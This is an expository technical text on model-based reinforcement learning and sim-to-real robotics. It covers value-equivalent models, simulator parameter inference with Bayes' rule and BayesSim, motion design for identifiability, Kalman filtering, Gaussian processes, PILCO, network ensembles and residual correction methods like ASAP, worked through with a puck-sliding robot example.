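*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every pair of policy and value function. A value function v gives a value for each state. The Bellman update for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value v of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and the resulting next states.

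For example, suppose a chute drops half of a robot's parcels on shelf A, where each earns 10 points, and half on shelf B, where they earn nothing. The robot's model predicts that every parcel lands on shelf C and earns 5. No parcel ever lands there, but the model's expected score of 5 per parcel is correct. If carrying a parcel by hand always earns 2, the robot is right to use the chute.

This freedom helps when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model in a limited class can fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains one that is. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full transition model has 39,600 free parameters. By their bound, matching ten independent value functions under every action may still leave 36,000 of them undetermined. Each additional policy or value function can narrow the choice, and only the exact transition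 model is right for every possible policy and value function.

In a later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues weakened the requirement so that the model only has to give the correct value of each policy. If it does so for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality, even if the model gets irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, completely wrong. The paper also shows that training MuZero, the game-playing system, approximately minimises the error in these values. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), these models correspond to a form of state abstraction that merges states in which each action has the same value under the chosen policies. This condition is looser than bisimulation, which also requires the transitions between groups of states to match.

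*VPFlow* (2026), a planner that learns from recorded data to reach goals, still uses this approach. It accepts a predicted state that has the right value for the goal, even if that state differs from the one that came next. A separate training term keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour.

### When the task changes

The main objection is that a model fitted to one task may fail at the next. Suppose the parcels become fragile, and any that land on shelf B break and lose the robot 20 points. The chute now earns −5 on average, and carrying by hand still earns 2. The old model predicts that every parcel lands on shelf C, so it still predicts 5 for the chute, and the robot goes on breaking parcels. A model that had predicted the shelves correctly would have needed only the new scores.

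*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-aware learning as a task-relevant misspecification, in which the model is right about values but may be wrong about what the agent will observe. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch in general is often acceptable for a single task but critical to address when the environment changes.

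Training on several tasks helps. In the parcel example, a model that gives the right average for both the old and new scores has to put half the parcels on A and half on B. In larger problems, the designer must guess which tasks will come up. The choice of policies also matters, even for a single task. Grimm and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that leaving out just one policy can make planning fail if that policy is the only optimal one.

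*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats value equivalence as a local test because it covers only the chosen policies and functions. The paper proposes instead that a model should never rank one policy above another that actually earns a higher return. A model that overestimated every return by 3 points would pass. The parcel model fails on the new task because it wrongly ranks the chute above carrying by hand.

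### How far a test world can shrink

All of this assumes the designer knows the agent's task, but someone who builds a simulated world to test unfamiliar AI agents before release doesn't know what the agents will value or try. Rosas and colleagues ask how much such a world can be simplified without any agent being able to notice. For every sequence of actions, their simplified model must give each sequence of outcomes exactly the same probability as the original does. The model can leave out details that no agent could detect, which for a simple robot include quantum effects and regions of the planet it cannot reach.

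Bisimulation is the obvious way to compress such a world, and it never changes what an agent observes. But it merges only states with identical futures, so it may not produce the smallest model. Suppose the probability of any future outcome from state D always equals its probability from A plus its probability from B minus its probability from C. D is then redundant although it matches none of the others, and the model can replace it with weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a model may use negative weights, a practical procedure can always reduce it to the minimum number of states while keeping the outcome probabilities correct. But nobody can sample a state with probability −1, so a tester can no longer follow the simulated world from state to state and see what is happening in it. The team knows of no general method for finding the smallest model without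 negative weights.

Models whose state contains only information from the past, the kind an agent could maintain as it acts, are simpler. Two histories can share a state if they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. For the doors, this leaves three states: no push yet, a push has failed, and the door is open. Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation reduces every predictive model of this kind to the same smallest one, the ε-transducer. It contains everything an agent could learn about its surroundings through its particular sensors and actions, so a tester could compare what the agent has learned against it.

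A tester may also want to run a model backwards from a bad outcome to find its cause. This is possible only if the next state and the action that led to it carry all the information that the whole sequence of actions gives about the previous state. For other models, the tester can still calculate which earlier states were likely, given what happened afterwards. The smallest model, the most readable one and the reversible one can all be different, so Rosas and colleagues advise designers to choose according to the purpose of the test.

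They prove their theorems for exact compression of a model that is already correct, and leave approximate versions to future work. If a simulator has the wrong friction, compressing it exactly gives a smaller simulator with the same wrong friction.

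## Inferring a simulator's parameters from robot data

To correct a wrong friction value in its model, the puck robot needs data from the real table and a rule for combining that data with its earlier estimate.

### Bayes' rule and the puck

Let θ stand for a simulator's unknown parameters and x for a recording from the real robot. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability of each setting before the recording. The *likelihood*, p(x | θ), is the probability of the recording if θ is the true setting. The *posterior*, p(θ | x), is the prior times the likelihood, divided by p(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

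Suppose the puck robot's prior for the friction coefficient μ is a bell curve with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05. Before the real shot, it makes some short practice slides and computes μ = v²/(2gd) from each slide's release speed v and stopping distance d. Measurement error gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.03.

When the prior and the errors in the readings follow bell curves, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average. The weight of each piece of information is its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The precision of the combined estimate is the sum of these precisions. The prior has precision 1/0.05² = 400, and each reading has precision 1/0.03² = 1,111.

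- After one reading of 0.25, the precision is 1,511. The mean is (400 × 0.30 + 1,111 × 0.25)/1,511 = 0.263, and the standard deviation is 1/√1,511 = 0.026.
- After four readings that average 0.25, the precision is 4,844, the mean is 0.254 and the standard deviation is 0.014.

If the robot aims for 1.0 m using an estimate m, the puck travels m/μ metres. It goes over the edge, at 1.15 m, if μ is below m/1.15, or about 13% less than the estimate. The posterior gives the probability of that:

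| Practice slides | Estimate of μ | Puck falls if μ is below | Distance below the estimate | Believed risk of falling | Actual distance if μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 ± 0.050 | 0.261 | 0.78 standard deviations | 22% | 1.20 m |
| 1 | 0.263 ± 0.026 | 0.229 | 1.33 standard deviations | 9% | 1.05 m |
| 4 | 0.254 ± 0.014 | 0.221 | 2.31 standard deviations | 1% | 1.02 m |

A single practice slide would have been enough to keep the puck on the table.

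These risks account only for uncertainty about friction. If the release speed also varies by 5% from shot to shot, the puck falls about 7% of the time even when the robot knows μ exactly. The estimate of μ narrows in the same way even if the table has two surfaces with different friction and no single value is right.

### Simulators produce samples, not probabilities

The puck calculation was easy because we could write down the likelihood, a bell curve around the true μ. A physics simulator has no formula for the likelihood. It computes a trajectory from the parameters, and if it includes random effects such as sensor noise or varying delays, each run produces a different trajectory. To get the probability of a particular recording, we'd have to add up the probabilities of every combination of random events that could have produced it. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that this is infeasible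 for most robot simulators because of their contact models, sensor models and numerical solvers.

But we can still run the simulator as often as we like. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters from the prior, simulates each draw, and keeps the draws whose results come within a small distance ε of the real recording. The kept draws approximate the posterior. A smaller ε improves the approximation but rejects more runs. For example, if a run has a one in ten chance of matching the recording on each of six independent measurements, the method keeps only one run in a million.

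Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, brought to robotics a method that uses every run. It has four steps:

1. Draw many parameter settings from the prior.
2. Simulate the robot with each setting and summarise the trajectory in a few numbers, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state and how strongly these changes go with the actions.
3. Train a network that takes the summary and outputs a probability distribution over the parameters, in the form of several overlapping bell curves. Training maximises the average log-probability that the network gives to the setting that really produced each summary.
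4. Summarise the real trajectories in the same way and feed them to the network. Its output is the estimated posterior.

The puck example shows why this works. If we simulate thousands of practice slides with μ drawn from the prior and keep only those with a reading near 0.25, their true values of μ have a mean of 0.263 and a spread of 0.026, the same as the earlier posterior. A network that learns to predict this distribution has learned the posterior without anyone writing down a likelihood.

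Ramos and colleagues tested BayesSim on seven simulated problems, from a pendulum to a Fetch robot arm that moves a puck. The "real" trajectories also came from the simulator, run with known parameters, so the tests measured how well the method recovers parameters when the simulator's form is exactly right. For the friction of a sliding puck, the prior was uniform from 0.1 to 1.0, and the posterior density at the true value was about ten times the prior density. BayesSim beat both earlier methods on this problem. Results were weaker on other problems, such as estimating the length of a pole balanced on a cart, where BayesSim scored below both earlier methods and hardly better than the prior. The team's plots show that a long, light pole and a short, heavy one can both explain the data.

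The team also compared policies trained on parameters drawn from the posterior with policies trained on the whole prior range. When the arm could stay with the puck and push it to the target, training on the whole range worked remarkably well, since the arm could correct its errors on the way. When the arm had one shot at sliding the puck to a distant target, the policy trained on the whole range did very poorly, and policies trained on the posterior earned clearly higher rewards near the true friction. Our robot's single shot and slow push differ in the same way.

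*Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) uses BayesSim as its baseline for inferring the properties of real rope-like objects of similar shape. It adjusts the range of allowed parameters during inference, which distinguished the objects more finely and measurably changed how the trained policies performed on them.

### Different parameters, same motion

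The cart's pole is an example of an *identifiability* problem. If two settings produce the same motion, you can't tell them apart from that motion, however much data you collect. The puck's mass is an extreme case because it cancels out of the stopping distance, so no number of slides would give any information about it.

Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where high resistance can come from a large mass, high friction or both. If the robot pushes slowly at constant speed, the force it needs is μmg, so it learns only the product of the friction coefficient μ and the mass m. A 1.0 kg block with μ = 0.30 and a 1.5 kg block with μ = 0.20 both need 2.94 N, and no amount of slow pushing can tell them apart. But if the robot accelerates the block at 2 m/s², the force is μmg + ma, which is 4.94 N for the lighter block and 5.94 N for the heavier one.

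A simulator with more parameters can closely match the recorded motion even when the parameter values are far from correct. *VID2SID* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted four parameters each for a robot finger and a soft tentacle, using only video. Its method gives paired videos of the simulator and the robot to a vision-language model, which proposes changes to the parameters. In tests where the true parameters were known, its average parameter error was 8.7% for the finger and 12.4% for the tentacle. Five standard search methods had errors of 28% to 98%, often because they settled on wrong values that compensated for each other. For the tentacle, the best of those five still predicted unseen motions almost as well as VID2SID, with an error of 10.0 pixels compared with 8.9. Each method had only ten rounds, and a longer search might have narrowed the difference in parameter error.

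Wrong parameter values that compensate for each other cause no problems until the robot moves in a way that makes them stop compensating. A robot that estimated the block's mass at 1.5 kg when it is really 1.0 kg will predict slow pushes perfectly, but it will push too hard the first time it has to accelerate the block.

### Choosing motions that separate the parameters

Engineers measure how informative a motion is with the *Fisher information matrix*. If f(s, a; θ) is the simulator's prediction of the next state and J_t is the change in that prediction per small change in each parameter at time t, then, for random errors of standard deviation σ,

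F = (1/σ²) Σ_t J_tᵀ J_t.

For one parameter, F is the precision that the data add. Each practice slide has F = 1,111. For several parameters, the inverse of F sets a lower limit on the variances and correlations of any unbiased estimate. When the robot pushes a block slowly, a small change in mass has the same effect on the force as a suitable small change in friction. F then has no inverse, because the data can't separate mass from friction.

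Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, used this to plan a robot's exploratory motions. In the first stage of their method, SPI-Active, the robot walks and jumps under existing policies, and a search algorithm looks for the mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor limits that make the simulator best match the recording. In the second, the algorithm searches in simulation for a sequence of commands that minimises the trace of F⁻¹, the sum of the lower bounds on the parameters' variances. The real robot then carries out these commands, and the team fits the parameters again. The commands are given to a walking policy that already works, because optimising the motion directly can produce erratic behaviour.

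The team tested the method on a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying a 4.7 kg payload, about a third of the robot's weight. They also tried the first stage on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The table gives each policy's error on the real robot, relative to a policy trained with the manufacturer's parameters plus the payload. "Wider randomisation" means training with roughly twice the usual range of simulated parameters, without fitting them.

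| Task | Wider randomisation | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, forward jump of 85 cm | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Go2, jump with a 135° turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Go2, following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Go2, following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| G1, following speed commands | 1.10 | 0.87 | not tested |

The first stage helped least with tilting, probably because the robot had not tilted much while collecting data. The second stage helped partly because its commands were planned, not only because it added data. In the forward jump, random second-stage commands gave a larger error than the planned ones, which brought the robot to within 3.6 cm of the target distance.

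The fitted model was better for these tasks, but its parameters were still wrong. The estimated mass of the robot's body rose by only 2.44 kg for a payload of 4.7 kg, and its estimated moment of inertia about the lengthwise axis rose from 0.025 to 0.391 kg·m². To add that much inertia, the payload would have to sit about 28 cm from that axis, but the team had mounted it at the lower rear of the body. Sobanbabu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted the data, or that the robot's motions did not provide enough information to tell some parameters apart.

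An October 2026 paper traces this kind of error to the criterion for choosing motions. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, point out that the trace of F⁻¹ can improve when the robot simply moves more vigorously, even if the effects of its parameters remain hard to tell apart. They analyse a simple system in which θ is the effect of a command u on the position, and φ is the damping that resists the speed ẋ. If the estimate of φ is wrong, the average error it causes in θ is

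(error in φ) × Σ u ẋ / Σ u².

A long, steady push keeps command and speed high together, so the sum Σ u ẋ is large and much of the error in φ carries over into θ. Alternating strong and weak commands makes this sum small. In the team's test, the simulator matched the recording almost down to the noise with either kind of motion. But the parameters fitted to the steady push were far off, and the model predicted a new motion much worse than it did after fitting to the alternating commands.

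For many parameters, the team uses the *Schur complement*, the information about one parameter that remains when all the others are free to compensate for it:

S_i = F_ii − F_i,rest (F_rest,rest)⁻¹ F_rest,i.

SPI-Active's criterion already contains this quantity, since the trace of F⁻¹ is the sum of 1/S_i. The new method, IDTD, divides out most of F_ii, which mainly reflects how vigorous the motion is. It splits a ten-second motion into five segments and scores each parameter by the segment that separates it best. It then adds the logarithms of the scores, so neglecting any one parameter sharply lowers the total.

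The team compared the methods in simulation, where the true parameters are known. Errors are percentages of the range searched:

| Robot | Parameters | Ordinary motion | SPI-Active | E-optimal | IDTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 quadruped | 50 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| G1 humanoid | 68 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The "E-optimal" criterion, which improves only the least certain combination of parameters, performed best on the small quadrotor. With policies retrained on the fitted parameters, the Go2 fell in 0.7% of trials using IDTD, 1.8% using SPI-Active and 2.6% using ordinary motion, compared with 22% for a policy trained without any fitting. Fitting the parameters at all therefore reduced falls much more than the choice of motion did.

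The difference was smaller still on a real Booster K1 humanoid. The team fitted 60 joint and motor parameters and measured how well the simulator predicted new motions. IDTD reduced the prediction error by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary motion and 10.0% for SPI-Active. Control improved little, perhaps because the robot's masses and inertias are hard to identify from its own sensors.

Exploration also matters when a team alternates between fitting a simulator and training a policy in it. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, warn that the two steps depend on each other, because a policy that hardly excites the robot produces bad data, which lead to bad parameters for training the next policy. Their method trains policies under different distributions of simulator parameters, measures each policy's return on the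 real robot, and searches for the distribution that gives the highest real return. This avoids the problem because the method doesn't try to match the robot's motion. Like a value-equivalent model, the resulting simulator need not be accurate to produce a good policy.

### One best setting or a whole posterior

SPI-Active and IDTD both end with a *point estimate*, a single best setting. In 2026 this is the more common practice, at least for legged robots. Son and colleagues fitted the G1 humanoid's parameters to 40 short recordings with the cross-entropy method, a search that samples settings, keeps the best and samples again near them, with up to 80 rounds of 640 settings. *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, describes SPI's fit as a least-squares problem:

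Σ ‖real state − simulated state‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

with weights on each term. The last term penalises settings that are far from the nominal values θ₀.

If the errors and the prior are both bell curves and the weights are their precisions, the setting that minimises this sum is the peak of the posterior given by Bayes' rule. For the puck, minimising (μ − 0.25)²/0.03² + (μ − 0.30)²/0.05² gives 0.263 again. But it doesn't give the uncertainty of ± 0.026, which isn't easy to recover in practice because engineers choose the weights by hand.

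Point estimates are popular mainly because they are convenient. A search that runs thousands of simulations in parallel needs no likelihood formula, gradients or pretrained network. It produces one set of physical values that an engineer can inspect and load into any simulator. To allow for the remaining uncertainty, a team can train the policy on a modest range of values around the estimate, as Sobanbabu and colleagues did, but the team has to guess that range.

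A posterior is worth the extra work when several parameter settings could explain the data. After only slow pushes, a good posterior for the block would be a long ridge of settings with the same μm, while a point estimate would give just one of those settings, with no indication that the others exist. However, the posterior network must be trained on enough simulated examples to cover the possibilities, which gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

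In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) addressed this problem for robots with up to 39 physical parameters. They trained a newer kind of network on a million simulated two-second recordings per robot. The network also inferred a correction for effects the simulator leaves out and for errors in the robot's terrain map. In all ten simulated settings, the true parameters had a higher probability density under its posteriors than under those of a BayesSim-style network.

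The hardware test used a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, with a broken front-left axle. On snow, the posterior singled out the front-left wheel as spinning almost freely and put the friction of all four wheels at about 0.4. BayesSim-style inference on the same data gave a spread of settings that did not identify the broken wheel. Yu and Liu then fine-tuned the driving policy with each method and ran it nine times on each of three rough outdoor courses:

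| How the policy adapted | Successful runs out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real data only, no fitted simulator | 7 |
| Point estimate from a search | 12 |
| BayesSim-style posterior | 13 |
| New posterior, without the corrections | 14 |
| New posterior, with the corrections | 19 |

On laboratory floors, every method succeeded in every run. Outdoors, using a posterior alone succeeded in only one or two more runs out of 27 than using a point estimate. Adding the corrections, which address errors that no parameter value can fix, helped more.

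### Parameters that drift

The true parameters have been constant so far. But batteries drain, motors warm up and surfaces wear, and the plain form of Bayes' rule adapts badly to such changes. After 100 practice slides, the puck robot's estimate has so little uncertainty that a new reading moves it only 1% of the way towards the new value. Suppose someone then polishes the table, and μ drops from 0.25 to 0.20. Ten slides later the estimate is still 0.246, so a shot aimed at 1.0 m travels 1.23 m and the puck falls off the table.

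A *Kalman filter* solves this by assuming that the parameter may have moved since the last reading. It keeps an estimate μ̂ and a variance P, and for each new reading z it does the following:

- Add a drift variance q to P.
- Compute the gain K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of a reading.
- Move the estimate to μ̂ + K(z − μ̂), and reduce the variance to (1 − K)P.

With q = 0, this is the earlier calculation in another form. For the first reading, K = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0009) = 0.735, and the estimate moves from 0.30 to 0.263. If the robot instead assumes that friction drifts by about 0.01 between slides (q = 0.0001), the gain K levels off at 0.28. Ten slides after the polishing, the estimate is 0.202 and the shot travels 1.01 m.

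The drawback is that the robot always remains uncertain about μ. The standard deviation of its estimate settles at about 0.016 however many slides it makes, and on a table with μ near 0.25 its estimated risk of falling stays at about 4% per shot. A smaller q would make the estimate steadier but slower to follow a real change.

A simulator's predictions usually don't change in proportion to its parameters, so an *extended* Kalman filter approximates them with a straight line near the current estimate. *Moving-horizon estimation*, which *Adaptive-MHE* uses, repeatedly fits the most recent stretch of data and drops older data. Aljalbout and colleagues describe repeated fitting to new real-world data as a recent trend, and note that engineers fit delays and control rates as well as physical parameters this way.

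A robot cannot identify the floor's friction while standing still, so its uncertainty about friction should grow until it moves again. If the filter's drift term is missing or too small, the robot may start moving with an outdated friction estimate and too much confidence in it.

Yu and Liu update their simulator only when a detector finds a large difference between the latest two seconds of motion and a normal reference. The system then computes a new posterior and fine-tunes the policy. The detector flagged every episode with the broken axle. But a slow change produces little difference between the two recordings, so the system may not react to it until engineers refit the model after the mission. The policy also does not automatically return to its earlier way of driving if the robot leaves the snow.

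## Learning the dynamics from data, with a measure of doubt

Fitting a friction coefficient helps only if the equation that contains it has the right form. When nobody can write down the right equation, a robot can instead learn the whole transition function from recorded states, actions and next states. Such a model can represent backlash or a polished patch of table even if nobody thought to include them. But it has no built-in physics to constrain its predictions beyond the data. With the formula d = v²/(2μg), a robot can predict a fast slide of the puck from one slow slide. Without it, many learned functions can fit the slow slides equally well and still disagree about the fast one. A learned model is therefore much more useful if it also predicts how uncertain each outcome is.

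### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. An engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs should be related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here α is the typical size of the outcomes, and ℓ is a length-scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have almost the same outcome, and inputs several ℓ apart are nearly independent. Given recorded outcomes y, the prediction at a new input is a bell curve with

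mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = α² − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

K holds the kernel values between the recorded inputs, k\* holds those between the new input and the recorded ones, and σ is the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of recorded outcomes. The variance starts at α² and shrinks near recorded inputs.

Suppose the puck robot makes one practice slide at 1.0 m/s, and the puck stops after 0.20 m. With α = 1 m, ℓ = 0.5 m/s and σ = 2 cm, the predictions are:

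| Release speed | Predicted distance | True distance (μ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 ± 0.02 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.12 ± 0.80 m | 0.46 m |
| 2.2 m/s | 0.01 ± 1.00 m | 0.99 m |

The means at the two higher speeds are useless because the predicted distance shrinks towards zero, the model's prediction before it has any data, although a faster puck can't stop in a shorter distance. The standard deviation also grows, and each true distance lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The variance formula doesn't contain y, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends on where the robot has practised but not on the outcomes it observed there.

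### PILCO

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used Gaussian processes to learn the control of real machines from scratch. Their method works in a loop:

1. Send random commands to the machine and record what happens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the data so far. It predicts the change in state, so far from the data it predicts no change.
3. Improve the policy inside the model, by following the gradient of the predicted cost.
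4. Run the new policy once on the machine, add the recording to the data and return to step 2.

Predicting many steps ahead is the difficult part. After one step, the predicted state is a bell curve instead of a point, so PILCO averages the next prediction over that curve. The variance of the next change then combines the Gaussian process's average variance in that region with the spread of its mean across the region. The exact result is no longer a bell curve, so PILCO replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, which is called moment matching. The predictions therefore spread out when a rollout passes through unfamiliar states. PILCO scores the policy on its average cost over this spread, so the score does not depend on a single guess about the dynamics.

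The cost is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. When the predicted state is far from the target, a wide spread therefore has a lower average cost than a narrow one, because part of it may reach the target. As a useful side effect, the policy tends to explore unfamiliar states early on. Near the target, a narrow spread has a lower average cost.

On a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum, PILCO learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience. Earlier methods that learned this task without prior knowledge needed at least ten times as much.

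In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) tested how much the variance mattered. In a simulated version of the task, PILCO succeeded 94.52% of the time, but it never succeeded when they kept the model's mean and dropped its variance. Random commands rarely bring the pendulum near upright, so the first model has no data there. Without the variance, the rollout follows one essentially arbitrary path that ends far from the target, where small changes to the policy make almost no difference to the cost.

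Some of that drop probably comes from PILCO's reliance on gradients. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) describes a similar method with a broader search. Without the variance, the method needed more data on the same task and failed more often, but it still worked some of the time.

PILCO treats the model's error at each step as independent noise, but real model errors tend to repeat. If the typical error is 1 cm per step, 25 independent errors add up to about 5 cm, while the same error repeated 25 times adds up to 25 cm. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledge that their method can therefore underestimate uncertainty, although moment matching usually gives a cautious estimate.

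Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. The computation per predicted step grows with the square of the number of data points, and Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation after 300 points, or 30 seconds of data at ten points a second. The usual kernel assumes smooth dynamics, which suits a swinging pendulum better than a foot hitting the floor.

### Ensembles of networks

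Neural networks can handle large datasets and abrupt changes, but they overfit small datasets, and a single network gives little sign of it. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, addressed this with a *probabilistic ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same task. They built it as follows:

1. Record N transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.
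2. For each of five networks, draw N transitions at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw. Some transitions appear several times and others not at all, so every network gets a slightly different dataset.
3. Train each network to output a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state.
4. For a new state and action, collect the predictions of all five networks.

The training in step 3 minimises the average of

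(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where y is the recorded next state. A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, so a network does best when its variance matches the real scatter in the data. This only works where there are data. Elsewhere, the variance from a single network can take any value, as Chua and colleagues warn.

The resampling in step 2 may be unnecessary. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, note that each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. In their experiments, random starting weights and training data order made the networks different enough, and resampling made the predictions worse.

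The ensemble's prediction is the average of its B bell curves:

p(s′ | s, a) = (1/B) Σ_b N(μ_b, σ_b²)

If μ̄ is the average of the means, the total variance is

(1/B) Σ_b σ_b² + (1/B) Σ_b (μ_b − μ̄)².

The first term, the noise that the networks predict, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the disagreement between the networks, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

For example, two networks might predict where the puck will stop. The robot has often practised short shots but has hardly any data on long ones.

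| | Network A | Network B | Average | Variance from noise | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short shot | 0.40 ± 0.04 m | 0.42 ± 0.04 m | 0.41 m | 0.0016 m² | 0.0001 m² |
| Long shot | 0.90 ± 0.09 m | 1.20 ± 0.12 m | 1.05 m | 0.0113 m² | 0.0225 m² |

For the short shot, nearly all the variance is noise. For the long shot, two thirds comes from disagreement between the networks, which a few long practice shots should remove. The networks' average prediction is 1.05 m, short of the table's edge at 1.15 m. But network A predicts almost no chance of the puck falling and network B predicts a 66% chance, so the ensemble's estimate of the risk is 33%.

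Chua and colleagues plan with the ensemble by simulating many copies of the robot, called particles, for each candidate sequence of actions. The cross-entropy method searches for the sequence with the best average reward, and the robot replans after each action. In one version, each particle uses the same network for its whole rollout, so that network's errors repeat from step to step. This avoids PILCO's assumption that model error is new, independent noise at each step.

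This method matched the final performance of two standard model-free algorithms on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, with 8 and 125 times less experience. It still needs more data than PILCO on small problems. PILCO reliably solved the simulated cart-pole swing-up after 150 to 200 recorded steps, while Chua and colleagues report that their own method performed about as well as one that took 2,000 steps on a cart-pole task. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a figure of under 100,000 steps for a wider set of simulated tasks, including the half-cheetah and an arm that pushes objects.

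Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is only a proxy for the model's error, which nobody can measure without knowing the true dynamics. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, tested this proxy on a pendulum with known equations. They trained an ensemble on data from a spiral-shaped part of the state space, then mapped the true error and the disagreement over the whole space. The two maps looked similar, with low values near the spiral and high values away from it. Their argument assumes that the networks can represent the true dynamics, and networks that share a wrong assumption can agree and be wrong.

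Ensembles now work on fast, unstable hardware. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) describe the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of real data and clearly beat a conventional predictive controller. During training, rules also stopped rollouts when the model became too uncertain.

### Keeping the simulator and learning its error

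Learning everything from data discards physics that engineers already know. The alternative is to keep the simulator and learn only its error, or *residual*. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) observes that the hardest simulator errors are structural, and a learned residual can correct some of them.

The simplest version adds a correction to the simulator's predicted next state. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (Lanier, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this to camera images by learning the correction in the compressed state of a world model trained in simulation. About 17 minutes of real driving was enough to adapt a small lane-following robot.

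Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the command instead. Their *delta-action model* Δ changes the action before the simulator applies it:

s′ = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

To train the delta-action model, the researchers start the simulator from a recorded real state, apply the recorded command plus the model's correction, and reward the model when the simulated next state matches the recorded one. A penalty keeps the corrections small. They then freeze the model, fine-tune the robot's policy in the corrected simulator, and run that policy on the real robot without the correction.

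The real puck went 1.2 m when shot at 2.43 m/s, but the simulated puck needs 2.66 m/s to go that far. From shots at several speeds, the model would learn to add 9.5% to every command. A policy trained in the corrected simulator would learn to command 2.21 m/s to reach the target, and that command also works on the real table, even though the simulator's friction is still wrong.

This works only if some command makes the simulator produce the real motion. For example, changing the release speed can't reproduce the path of a puck that curves sideways. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that correcting joint targets can't capture some motor effects, and also tests a network that corrects the torque at every simulation step.

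### ASAP on a humanoid

The team first used a second simulator, IsaacSim, in place of the real world. They recorded motions of the Unitree G1 humanoid there and replayed the commands in their training simulator, IsaacGym. The table gives the average position error of the robot's body parts, in millimetres:

| Method | After 0.25 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected simulator | 19.5 | 80.8 |
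| Fitted parameters | 19.4 | 77.6 |
| Correction to the predicted state | 24.4 | 68.1 |
| ASAP | 19.9 | 37.9 |

ASAP made no difference over a quarter of a second but halved the error over a full second. The correction to the predicted state overfitted, and its errors grew as the rollout continued. For the robot's pose relative to its trunk, however, this correction had a slightly lower error than ASAP (21.5 mm compared with 22.9 mm).

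Better replay did not always improve the policy much. On medium-difficulty motions in IsaacSim, fine-tuning with ASAP reduced the tracking error only from 114 to 112 mm. On hard motions in a third simulator, Genesis, it reduced the error from 175 to 129 mm. Adding random noise to the commands during fine-tuning also helped there, though less, so part of ASAP's benefit may come from making the policy more robust in general.

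On the real robot, the main obstacle was collecting enough data. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded motions, and the agile movements overheated the motors and broke two robots. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate. The tracking error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a one-legged balancing pose that was not in the correction's training data. Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the original policy in these tests, so the evidence for its advantage over fitted parameters comes only from simulation.

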